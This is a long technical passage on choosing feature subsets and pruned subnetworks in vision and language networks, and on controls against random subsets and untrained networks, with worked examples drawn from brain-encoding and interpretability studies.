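To see where the surviving weights were, Cao and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 125 and used the largest that kept the score within 10 per cent of the score from fine-tuning. According to their table, this was 25 for parts of speech and dependencies and 5 for names. They then counted the surviving weights in each layer's attention heads. In BERT, the weights for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, those for dependencies were higher, and those for names were highest. In the copy with the reset encoder, the weights were spread evenly over the layers. Earlier researchers had found the same order with a different method, training a separate classifier on each layer.

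Too strong a penalty hides what the model learned in pretraining. At a penalty of 125, the pretrained model's score on names fell to 50.67, below the 57.56 of the copy with a reset encoder. An analyst who looked only at the smallest masks might conclude that pretraining had taught BERT nothing about names.

### Subnetworks that do better than the full network

A mask can also raise accuracy. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained one version of a small transformer to translate English sentences into Japanese and another to turn them into logical formulas. They then tested the model on sentence structures absent from training. Phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects in the training sentences, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam", but in the test they described indirect objects, as in "gave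 the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

Kumon and Yanaka then learned masks on some of the new sentences and tested them on the rest. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly right:

| Task | New position of the phrase | Full network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
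| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

The subnetworks kept roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the weights, so they were not small. Some of the removed weights had apparently been interfering with a better solution. But the mask had a separate gate for every weight, and those gates were trained on examples of the structure that the full network had not been trained on, so part of the improvement may have come from fitting the mask.

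High accuracy did not mean that the subnetwork had learned the grammatical rule. Kumon and Yanaka tested this by erasing information about grammatical structure from the activations. Accuracy on indirect objects fell almost to zero when they erased all information about how words group into phrases. It fell much less when they erased only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects, although a network that applied the rule should have failed. They conclude that the subnetwork relied partly on some other solution, which it had acquired early in training.

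### Adding necessity to the objective

The methods described so far search for a part of the network that is sufficient for the task. Others also require that the rest of the network can't do the task. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes one, DiscoGP, which learns masks for weights and for the connections between components. The three terms of its loss favor masks where the kept part reproduces the full model's output, the rest gives close to random predictions, and the kept part is small. The second term discourages leaving a working backup outside the circuit. But because the masks were trained to make the remainder perform poorly, its poor performance is no longer independent evidence that the circuit is necessary. The analyst needs a new test for that, on other inputs or with another kind of ablation.

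Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed JuntaLearner to find important attention heads in networks where some heads back up others. The method gives each head a trainable score. At every step it adds random noise to the scores, takes the *k* highest-scoring heads, and replaces their activations with values from an altered prompt. It raises the scores of heads in the sets that do the most damage. The size *k* starts large, so that a primary head and its backup are often disrupted together, and then shrinks to separate the important heads from the others. On GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads it ranked highest generally hurt task performance more than removing those chosen by gradient scores. Starting with large sets also worked better on all three models than disrupting one head at a time.

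By default, JuntaLearner ranks heads by how much damage removing them does, but the top-ranked heads may not be sufficient on their own. To look for a sufficient set, the analyst can start from the altered prompt and score heads by how much of the behaviour returns when only those heads receive their original values.

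## Deciding how small is small enough

Every selection method described so far can return subsets of many sizes. The lasso gives a different subset for each penalty, and repeated pruning leaves a series of smaller and smaller networks. An analyst can score each one on held-out inputs and plot score against size. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, and setting a tolerance means picking a point on it. As the three-feature example showed, this choice can affect which features remain as well as how many.

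The curve below is invented. The scores are correlations between a readout's predictions and a recorded response, each with a standard error of 0.025.

| Features | Score | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.55 | 92% |
| 64 | 0.58 | 97% |
| 256 | 0.595 | 99% |
| 1,024 (all) | 0.60 | 100% |

### Rules for picking a point

The simplest rule is to take the smallest subset that keeps a fixed share of the full score. Keeping 90 per cent of the full score of 0.60 means reaching 0.54, which takes 16 features. Keeping 95 per cent (0.57) takes 64, and keeping 99 per cent (0.594) takes 256. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore takes 16 times as many features and raises the correlation by 0.045.

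The answer also depends on the measure of performance. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so 16 features explain 0.30 of the variance and the full set explains 0.36. The 16 features therefore keep only 84 per cent of the explained variance, and applying the 90 per cent rule to variance gives 64 features instead of 16. With classification accuracy, the analyst should first subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. On a yes-or-no task where guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, a fall from 80 to 72 per cent keeps 90 per cent of the accuracy but only 73 per cent of the improvement over guessing.

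The one-standard-error rule, which Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984 for pruning decision trees, selects the smallest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. Here the limit is 0.575, so the rule selects 64 features. The rule is more lenient when the data are worse. With a quarter of the data, the standard error would double to 0.05, and 16 features would just be enough. With four times the data, the standard error would halve, and the rule would require 256 features.

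The rule can also dismiss a real drop in score as noise. Suppose the full model scores 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 on five sets of test images, and a subset scores 0.02 less on each. The full model's mean has a standard error of 0.035, so the rule accepts the subset. But the drop is the same on all five sets, so it is unlikely to be chance. Calculating the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores is better, since both models were tested on the same images.

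An absolute target, such as the loss of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues set for their circuits, lets analysts compare networks whose full scores differ, but the number is hard to justify. A share of the noise ceiling is easier to justify because the ceiling is the best score any model could reach. If the ceiling for the invented curve were 0.75, reaching 75 per cent of it would take 64 features, reaching 80 per cent would take all 1,024, and no subset would reach 90 per cent. A share of the full score, by contrast, can always be reached, even when the full model is poor.

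When there are many targets, an average score can hide the ones that need more features. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used language models' activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories or watching a film. Their method predicts all recording sites through a small set of shared directions. They increased the number of directions step by step and, to avoid relying on an average, recorded the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the scores across sites each time. They stopped when all five had reached 99 per cent of their own maximum, leaving out any percentile that never rose above 0.005.

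By this rule, a set of directions numbering 1 to 3 per cent of the model's dimensions was enough, which was about 20 directions in one of the three datasets. This count is informative because many sites share the same directions; for a single site, it would always be one. Directions learned from other participants also worked well for a new person.

### Counting in bits

Description length measures size and error in the same unit. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the images and the backbone, but only the sender has the recorded responses. The sender can transmit the readout first and then only the readout's errors. The best readout makes the whole message shortest.

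Naming *k* of *n* features takes log₂ of the number of possible subsets of that size. Each weight takes a further 8 bits, say. If the errors are normally distributed, a readout with correlation *r* shortens the message about *N* responses by

−(*N*/2) × log₂(1 − *r*²) bits.

For the invented curve, the net savings in bits are:

| Features | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses | 100,000 responses |
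|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 | 1,190 | 12,510 |
| 16 | 16 | 2,355 | 25,743 |
| 64 | −557 | 2,105 | 28,728 |
| 256 | −2,558 | 279 | 28,649 |
| 1,024 | −7,870 | −4,973 | 24,001 |

The best size is 4 features with 1,000 responses, 16 with 10,000 and 64 with 100,000. More data justify a larger readout because the number of bits needed to describe the readout stays the same, while the number of bits it saves grows with the data. The best size also depends on the precision of the weights. If 4 bits per weight gave the same scores, the best sizes would be 16, 16 and 256 features.

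*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applies this idea to probes. One of its two methods does not require choosing a precision. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. If the backbone makes a property easy to read, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks take few bits to send. A probe can also learn arbitrary labels with high accuracy, but the message is then much longer.

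*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) compares networks by the whole curve of best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, rather than at a single point. This is useful when two curves cross, because the ranking then depends on the tolerance chosen.

### Choosing the size on separate data

The data used to choose the size can't also give a fair final score. Suppose the required score is 0.57 and a subset's true score is 0.56. If the standard error is 0.025, the subset passes about one time in three. When it passes, its measured score averages 0.587, so reporting the measured score overstates the true one. The more sizes the analyst tries, the more likely it is that one passes by luck.

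The usual remedy is to divide the inputs into three parts: one for selecting features and fitting weights, one for choosing the size, and one for the final score. When inputs are scarce, the analyst can use nested cross-validation. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* with brain responses to 515 photographs. They divided the data into five parts, held out each part in turn for testing, and chose the number of directions by further splits within the other four.

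The analyst must also select features using only the training data. With 480 images, the best of 10,000 unrelated features would typically correlate with the target at about 0.18 by chance. If the analyst selects that feature using all the images, the chance correlation extends to the images later set aside for testing, so the feature seems to predict them. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) avoided this problem in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, where they predicted the responses of neurons in three visual areas of the macaque brain. For each training split, they adjusted the lasso penalty until it selected the desired number of units, from 5 to 1,000, and then refitted the weights with a penalty on their squares.

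### A nearly flat curve for the human visual cortex

BOLDreams, a brain-imaging study by Hussain and Uludag, gives one of the clearest examples of a curve that barely rises. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains functional MRI scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Hussain and Uludag used only the four participants who completed every session, with 8,859 training images and 982 test images for each.

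They compared three backbones: AlexNet, the somewhat larger VGG-11, and an image network from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. They took 1,152 filters from AlexNet, 2,752 from VGG-11 and 4,480 from CLIP. For each voxel *v* the prediction is

β_v = sum over layers ℓ and filters *k* of *w*ₖ,ᵥ^ℓ⟨ρ_v^ℓ, φₖ^ℓ⟩ + *b*_v.

φ is a filter's map, and ρ is a grid of weights that describes where in the picture the voxel responds. The brackets mean multiplying the two position by position and adding up the results. The weight *w* sets how much that filter counts.

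To prune the readout, they ranked the filters in each layer by the standard deviation of their activations over the training images and kept the top 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They trained each version once with the backbone frozen and once with fine-tuning, which also adjusts the backbone's weights. Fine-tuning failed for CLIP, which left 45 versions to compare.

The number of filters had very little effect on the average correlation with the test responses. AlexNet fine-tuned with 10 per cent of its filters did best by a small margin, and it also did reasonably well with 1 per cent, or about a dozen filters. The frozen AlexNet lost a little accuracy at the smallest sizes. The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing the percentage, so luck on the test images may partly explain the small lead of the best of the 45 versions.

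Fine-tuning can also make the remaining filters carry information that the removed filters carried before. The nearly flat curves of the frozen backbones are therefore better evidence that a small share of the original features is enough.

Models with similar accuracy produced very different preferred images. Hussain and Uludag started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the predicted response of a brain region. For regions that respond to faces, AlexNet produced animal features, often resembling dogs. CLIP with 1 per cent of its filters also produced animal-like features, but the full CLIP model produced human faces. For regions that respond to written words, the full CLIP model produced some recognisable letters, while AlexNet and VGG-11 produced simple edges. Coarser properties were similar across the backbones. All of them produced larger rings for regions that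 respond to more peripheral parts of the visual field.

Hussain and Uludag conclude that there should be a "maximally minimal" model, *M*₀, with the fewest parameters that still predict the signal. They write a larger model as *M*₀ ⊕ *M*₁, where *M*₁ contains connections that are compatible with the signal but hardly affect the prediction. For example, a voxel's response might indicate only that a face is present, while CLIP adds details of eyes and skin that it learned from captioned pictures. Evidence for *M*₁ must therefore come from other sources, such as electrical recordings or behaviour.

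The study proposes this model but doesn't rule out others that predict equally well. If a small AlexNet readout and a small CLIP readout predict a voxel equally well but prefer different images, the brain data support only the features that all equally good models share, such as the rings.

The ranking also limits what we can learn from the curve. A filter's standard deviation doesn't depend on the target, so the ranking picks the same filters for every voxel, whether it responds to edges or to faces. It does depend on scale, so multiplying a filter's output by ten moves it up the ranking but adds no information. A better selection might do as well with fewer filters. When Paris and Finn chose directions by how much the language model's activations varied along them, they needed hundreds to match the tens they had chosen using the brain data. A flat curve also doesn't show that the ranking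 found special filters, since random subsets sometimes match a full layer, as the next section shows.

### Few features or many dimensions

If a dozen filters predict the visual cortex almost as well as a thousand, one might expect the best backbones to be simple ones. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found the opposite. They measured how many directions a layer uses by its effective dimensionality,

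(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the layer's principal components. Four equal variances give 4. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2.

Among 568 layers from 46 networks, the layers with higher effective dimensionality better predicted recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps the animal recognise objects. The relationship also held among networks compared at the same layer, so depth alone doesn't explain it. Elmoznino and Bonner also found it in a human object area, but not in the monkey's first visual area. An earlier study by Conwell and colleagues found no such relationship among trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that that study mixed very different architectures and counted variation across positions in the image, which their own measure averages out.

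A high-dimensional backbone is compatible with a small readout, because a backbone with more varied features is more likely to include the few needed to predict a given neuron. Elmoznino and Bonner fit the monkey data using only 25 weighted sums of each layer's features. They also state that their method can't measure the dimensionality of the cortex, and that their theory predicts an advantage for high-dimensional networks even if the brain's representation is simple.

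Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, studied the brain directly, using the same dataset as BOLDreams. They looked for patterns across voxels that varied together in repeated viewings of the training images, then tested whether those patterns repeated for new images. They detected reliable signals over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. In one participant, the variance of the *k*th dimension fell roughly as *k*^−1.6.

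With this rate of decline, a few dimensions can account for most of the score. If the rate held exactly over 10,000 dimensions, the first ten would contain 82 per cent of the variance and the first hundred 96 per cent. A model could predict none of the other 9,900, which would contain the remaining 4 per cent, and still satisfy a 95 per cent rule. But Gauthaman and colleagues found reliable information about the images in such weak dimensions.

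Nakamura and colleagues found a much lower number using the 515 photographs that all participants in that dataset had viewed repeatedly. They randomly split the repeated responses into two halves, predicted one half from the other, and identified which directions in a brain region's responses these predictions recovered consistently. In the early and intermediate visual areas, three directions held 88.6 per cent of the total weight.

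Both results can be correct, because the methods differ in how weak a signal they can detect. Nakamura and colleagues require a direction to reappear in separate predictions, and each of their test sets has only about 103 images. Gauthaman and colleagues average over large groups of dimensions, so they can detect a shared signal even when no single dimension stands out. They also found that more images made the weakest dimensions more reliable.

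Predicting a single voxel can also require few features even if predicting the whole visual cortex requires many, since different voxels may depend on different features. In BOLDreams, each filter produces a whole map, and voxel predictions can use values from different positions in it. A dozen filters can therefore supply hundreds of separate numbers, so a small share of filters doesn't imply a low-dimensional brain response.

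### How noise and limited data flatten a curve

Noise in the target shrinks the differences between models' scores. Suppose a small readout would correlate at 0.70 with a noise-free response and a large one at 0.80. If only a quarter of the recorded variance repeats from one viewing to the next, both correlations halve, to 0.35 and 0.40. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and is easier to mistake for chance. A rule based on a share of the full score still leads to the same choice, but the one-standard-error rule may now select the small readout.

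Too few training inputs penalise large readouts, because each extra weight adds some error of its own. If *k* normally distributed features leave a share *u* of the variance unexplained even with perfect weights, least squares fitted to *N* inputs has an expected error on new inputs of

*u* × (1 + *k*/(*N* − *k* − 1)).

Suppose 100 features leave 50 per cent of the target's variance unexplained and 400 leave 40 per cent. With 1,000 training inputs, the expected errors are 0.56 for the small readout and 0.67 for the large one. With 10,000 they are 0.51 and 0.42, so the larger readout is better. A penalty on the weights reduces this dependence on the amount of training data but doesn't remove it.

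Limited data may also explain why pruning sometimes seems to make a network more like the brain. In *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, Anand, Sen and Roy (2021) set up to 80 per cent of ResNet-50's weights to zero and found that the pruned network predicted macaque recordings with less error. They suggest that pruning removed irrelevant information. But they used a small neural network as the readout and fitted it on only 3,200 images, so the pruned features may simply have been easier to fit.

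An analyst can check for these effects by redrawing the curve with half of the training inputs. If the best size grows with the amount of data, the curve does not yet show how many features the target needs. The analyst can also raise the largest size tested. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, a 2026 study of 66 people, increasing the description of a film's content from 64 to 128 numbers improved predictions substantially and changed where in the brain they worked. At 128, they were significant across most of the cortex, including frontal regions involved in control.

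The steep part of a curve can be more informative than the flat part. Yerxa and colleagues found that trained networks generally differed most from networks with random weights when the readout could use only a few units. In the first visual area, the random network came close to a standard trained one only when the readout could use hundreds of units per neuron. Comparing the networks only at full size would have hidden most of this difference.

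### Whether a smaller network is easier to understand

Wong and colleagues' sparse last layer helped people predict a classifier's outputs, but pruning weights inside a backbone doesn't necessarily make the backbone easier to understand, because a neuron with fewer inputs may still respond to the same confusing mixture of things.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained. They then compared each unit's map with images in which people had labelled every pixel by colour, texture, object and so on. They marked the positions where the unit was in the top 0.5 per cent of its activations and calculated

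pixels both active and labelled / pixels active or labelled.

A unit counted as interpretable if this ratio exceeded 0.05 for some concept. The threshold is lenient. If a unit is active on 200 pixels and 60 of them fall on a dog that covers 1,000 pixels, the ratio is 60/1,140, or 0.053, so the unit passes.

The number of interpretable units, out of 2,048, stayed about the same until fewer than 16.8 per cent of the weights remained, which is also when accuracy began to fall. Within the usual tolerance, pruning therefore neither reduced nor increased interpretability by this measure. With 89 per cent of the weights removed, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those still matched the same concept. Just over half of the originally interpretable units therefore kept their concept, even though retraining could have changed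 it.

A second measure gave a similar result for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) scored each unit by how well a computer model of visual similarity, standing in for a human judge, could predict the unit's response to new images from examples that excite it strongly or weakly. The correlation between this score and the share of weights pruned was 0.092, so pruning accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the score.

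The score measures only how well we can understand individual units. Some networks that were pruned but not retrained classified about 0.1 per cent of images correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories, yet their units still scored highly. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a unit that responds to a colour is easy to predict even when the network's decisions are useless. So we can't tell from an unchanged score whether pruning made the decisions easier to explain.

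Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, examined decisions more directly by mapping which pixels influenced the answer and measuring how much of that influence fell on the object. Pruning generally made the maps worse, but accuracy and map quality both improved at 15 per cent sparsity in ResNet-18 and at about 26 per cent in ResNet-50. One of the two transformers showed no such improvement at any level. With many sparsity levels compared on several measures, some are likely to look better by chance, so these levels need confirmation on newly trained networks.

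*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on three small language models before and after pruning, without retraining the models. It counted a feature as surviving if its direction closely matched that of a feature in the autoencoder trained after pruning and each was the other's best match. Rarely active features survived much more often than common ones. When a method that considers both weight size and input activity removed 30 per cent of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, 96 per cent of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 57 per cent of the most common fifth.

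This may not show that pruning removes generic features and leaves specialised ones, because the autoencoders are unstable. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model, pruned or unpruned, from different random starting points, fewer than 4 per cent of the features matched. Their comparisons across pruning levels use a single reference seed. If both autoencoders in a pair started with the same random weights, some features may match because they changed little during training. Rare features would be the most likely to match for this reason, since they are active on fewer examples.

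Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's output. They replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving out one feature at a time, and measured how far the predictions moved. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average shift was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. But the reconstruction missed about 37 per cent of the variance in the activations, an error that affects both groups equally and could hide a difference between single features. A fairer test would compare each reconstruction that leaves out a feature with the complete one, so that only the missing feature differs.

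## Comparing the result with random subsets and untrained networks

Suppose an analyst searches the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of ResNet-50 and finds 400 that classify a new set of photographs nearly as well as the whole layer does. Perhaps any 400 would have done as well, so this result alone doesn't show that the network keeps the relevant information in these neurons. If the analyst trained a mask inside the network instead, the mask may have learned the task. A flexible search can also find features that seem to fit even when the labels are meaningless. The analyst can check for these errors by randomising the choice of features, the backbone's weights or the target, one at a time, and repeating the procedure.

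### Random subsets of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, kept random subsets of neurons from the layer just before the output of image networks and trained a new linear readout on each subset. With a random 20 per cent of that layer's neurons in ResNet-50, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, came within 5 per cent of the full layer's. They call this diffused redundancy, meaning that the layer repeats the information so evenly across its neurons that almost any large enough sample of them contains it.

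To measure it, they choose a share δ of the full score and find the smallest number *f* for which random subsets of *f* neurons reach that share on average. For a layer of *n* neurons,

diffused redundancy = 1 − *f*/*n*.

This is the share of neurons that one can discard at random. Nanda and colleagues tried only a few sizes and drew five subsets of each, so the values are approximate. For δ = 0.9 they are:

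| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (a transformer) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

About 205 random neurons from ResNet-50 are enough to keep 90 per cent of the full accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower, takes about 1,640. Reaching that level with 400 chosen neurons would therefore show that the choice mattered on Flowers, but not on CIFAR-10, where fewer random neurons do as well.

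A random subset can predict the signal well when every neuron carries it. Suppose each neuron carries the same signal, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 4. Averaging *k* neurons reduces the noise variance to 4/*k*, so the readout explains *k*/(*k* + 4) of the signal's variance. One neuron explains 20 per cent, and any 36 explain 90 per cent. But if only one of 2,048 neurons carried the signal, a random subset of 400 would include it about one time in five.

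To explain why random subsets still work, Nanda and colleagues compared *k* random neurons with the layer's first *k* principal components, which keep as much of the variance as any *k* directions can. Readouts from random neurons did worse than readouts from the components when *k* was below about 20 per cent of the layer, but nearly as well above that. A large random sample seems to capture most of what *k* numbers can. Random weighted sums of all the neurons did clearly worse than random single neurons, so the result depends on the directions the network learned.

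The layer also has to be wide. A ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in its last layer needed more than 90 per cent of them. In wide layers, random subsets can work even without a new readout. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) set all but a random sample of last-layer neurons to zero and left the other parameters unchanged. Above a threshold size, the sample performed about as well as a complete network of the same width as the sample. The effect also occurs outside neural networks. In *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025), 200 random features from a gene-expression dataset, about 0.4 per cent of the total, predicted about as well as the full set.

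Average accuracy can hide a drop in performance. Nanda and colleagues found that when they dropped neurons, the errors were mostly in a few categories, so an analyst should also compare the scores for each category.

### Reading the random baseline

The random subsets should go through the same steps as the chosen one. If the analyst refits the readout for the chosen features, each random subset needs a refit too. *Geometric Stability* (2026) draws 100 random halves of the features and keeps the training and test inputs fixed, so that differences in accuracy come from the features rather than the inputs.

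A chosen subset can be judged by its rank among random subsets of the same size. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, and identifies a circuit of 6 of its 16 attention heads. Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The circuit's AUC was 0.953, while 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125. Rank is more informative here than the circuit's distance from the average, which is only 0.7 standard deviations, because the scores are skewed, with some sets below 0.65 and none able to exceed 1. Only 8 of the 200 random sets scored at least as high as the circuit. Counting the circuit as one more draw gives 9/201, or a probability of about 4.5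 per cent that a random set would rank so high.

That is reasonable evidence that the choice of heads matters, but weak evidence that this circuit is the only one. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, so if 4 per cent of those sets perform as well as this one, that is about 320 sets.

Comparing the chosen features with the lowest-ranked ones can be misleading, because a ranking can pass that test without beating random selection. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, looked for neurons that predict, before a language model starts its answer, whether the answer will be false. They ranked neurons by how much their average contribution differed between true and false answers, and trained a linear classifier on the top few thousand. In Mistral 7B, the top-ranked neurons reached an AUC of 0.825 and the bottom-ranked ones 0.507, close to guessing, but random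 neurons averaged 0.829. Random neurons also did slightly better than the top-ranked ones in the other two models. The ranking could identify useless neurons, but the ones it placed highest probably carried much of the same information as each other.

The ranking was more useful for very small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with 250 random sets of the same size, each with the same number of neurons from each layer. Later layers usually predict better, so without this matching a method could score well merely by choosing good layers. On one collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in every model, with the largest margin for the smallest sets. On a second collection, which tests common misconceptions, selection helped Mistral up to 64 neurons and Llama up to 128, but never helped Qwen.

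### A selection method that uses no labels

A September 2026 study found the same dependence on size with a method that ignores the target altogether. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, record only whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative and count how often each pattern of signs occurs. When they drop some neurons, patterns that differed only in those neurons become indistinguishable. They then divide the merged probability equally among the original patterns and measure how far the result is from the true frequencies:

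mapping entropy = sum over patterns of *p* × log(*p*/*p̄*),

where *p* is a pattern's true frequency and *p̄* the reconstructed one. The method keeps the subset with the lowest mapping entropy.

Suppose two neurons produce the patterns ++, +−, −+ and −− with frequencies 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. If we keep only the first neuron, we know that it is + 80 per cent of the time and − 20 per cent of the time. Dividing each share equally between its two patterns gives the correct frequencies, so the mapping entropy is zero. If we keep only the second neuron, the same calculation gives every pattern a frequency of 0.25, and the mapping entropy is 0.28 bits. The method therefore keeps the first neuron, even if the target depends on the second.

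Despite this limitation, the selected neurons did better than most random subsets when few neurons remained. Mele and colleagues tested networks with 30 hidden neurons, adjusting only the output's intercept after pruning. On an artificial classification task, selection had a clear advantage at 8 and 12 neurons, a smaller one at 15 and 18, and none at 22. On a task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, it helped most between about 3 and 12 neurons. The advantage shrinks in larger subsets partly because they overlap more. Two subsets of 22 neurons out of 30 must share at least 14, whereas two random subsets of eight share about two on average. Mele and colleagues did not compare their method with methods that use labels, so it is unclear how good its subsets are beyond being better than chance.

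A chosen subset's score is evidence about those particular neurons when few matched random subsets of the same size score as well. If most of them do, the information is widespread in the layer, and that many neurons are enough to read it. It helps to report how many random neurons would reach the same score, as in "sixteen selected neurons do as well as 200 random ones." Even when the chosen subset beats random ones, other neurons may carry the same information.

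### Masks that teach a network

Masks inside a network need a different control, because masking can make the network compute a new function. Suppose four connections with weights 0.7, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 carry the same input to a neuron. Together they multiply the input by 0.4. Removing the last connection changes the multiplier to 0.5, and keeping only the second and third changes it to −0.2. Masking four fixed weights can produce up to 16 multipliers, so choosing which weights to keep is a coarse form of training.

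In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) deliberately used masks in this way. They froze the weights of networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer and a score for each frozen weight. A weight kept its value if its score was at least 0.005 and became zero otherwise. On Flowers, training just the final layer of VGG-16 gave an error of 20.0 per cent. Adding the mask reduced this to 7.2 per cent, slightly below the 7.4 per cent from fine-tuning all the weights, although the mask set only 4.5 per cent of them to zero.

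Such a mask can hold far more information than the training labels contain. Flowers has 2,040 training pictures in 102 categories, so the labels take about 13,600 bits, while a mask over VGG-16 has more than 130 million. High accuracy on the training pictures would therefore prove nothing. High accuracy on new pictures shows that the mask learned something general, but not that the network already contained a flower classifier.

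Mallya and colleagues also trained masks on a ResNet-50 with random weights. Its error on Flowers was 71 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the pretrained network and about 99 per cent for guessing. On a set of sketches in 250 categories, its error was only 44 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the pretrained network. Some of the random network's success may come from its new final layer, but they do not report how well that layer does on random features without a mask.

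Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed this doubt by training no weights at all, not even in the final layer. Each weight has a score, and the network uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. For a weight *w* that carries activation *z* into a neuron, each training step changes the score *s* by

*s* ← *s* − α × *g* × *w* × *z*,

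where *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's total input and α is the step size. The score rises when the weight's contribution would lower the loss. Unused weights also receive updates, so they can return.

Keeping 30 per cent of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 in this way gave a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, the same as a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights. Training only selected which of the random weights to keep and did not change their values. *Slot Machines* (2021) gives similar evidence from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Choosing each connection's weight from two fixed random values gave 97.0 per cent accuracy, and choosing from eight gave 98.2 per cent.

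Ramanujan and colleagues explain why good subnetworks should exist by counting. If a given subnetwork works with probability *q*, and there are *S* subnetworks, the chance that none works is roughly

(1 − *q*)^*S*.

A network with just 40 weights has about 1.1 trillion subnetworks. If each has a 1 in 100 billion chance of working, the chance that none works is about 1 in 60,000. This calculation assumes that subnetworks are independent, which is false because they share weights, but it shows how quickly the number of subnetworks outgrows the difficulty of the task.

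The same argument suggests that a mask is less likely to have learned the task itself if it keeps very few weights, or has one gate per filter instead of one per weight, because fewer subsets are then possible. Ten weights, for example, have 252 subsets of five but only ten subsets of one. In the experiments on random networks, accuracy was best when 30 to 70 per cent of the weights remained and worst near the extremes.

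### Running the control on an untrained network

The analyst resets the backbone to random weights, repeats the search with the same type of mask, penalty, training data and readout over several random seeds, and compares the two networks at the same subnetwork size. If the random network does as well as the pretrained one, the score is no evidence that pretraining taught the backbone anything about the target. A large gap, such as the roughly 33 points that *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* reports for parsing with BERT, shows that the pretrained weights helped. The mask may still have combined useful pieces of the network in a new way instead of finding a part that already computed the target. The case for an existing part is stronger if the full network already performs the behaviour and the analyst neither retrains the weights nor adds a new readout.

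The distribution of the random weights also affects the comparison. In Ramanujan and colleagues' Wide ResNet-50, weights drawn from a normal distribution gave 68.0 per cent accuracy, while weights of equal size with random signs gave 73.3 per cent. A badly scaled random network can therefore make the pretrained one look better than it should. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer avoids this because it preserves their sizes and changes only their arrangement.

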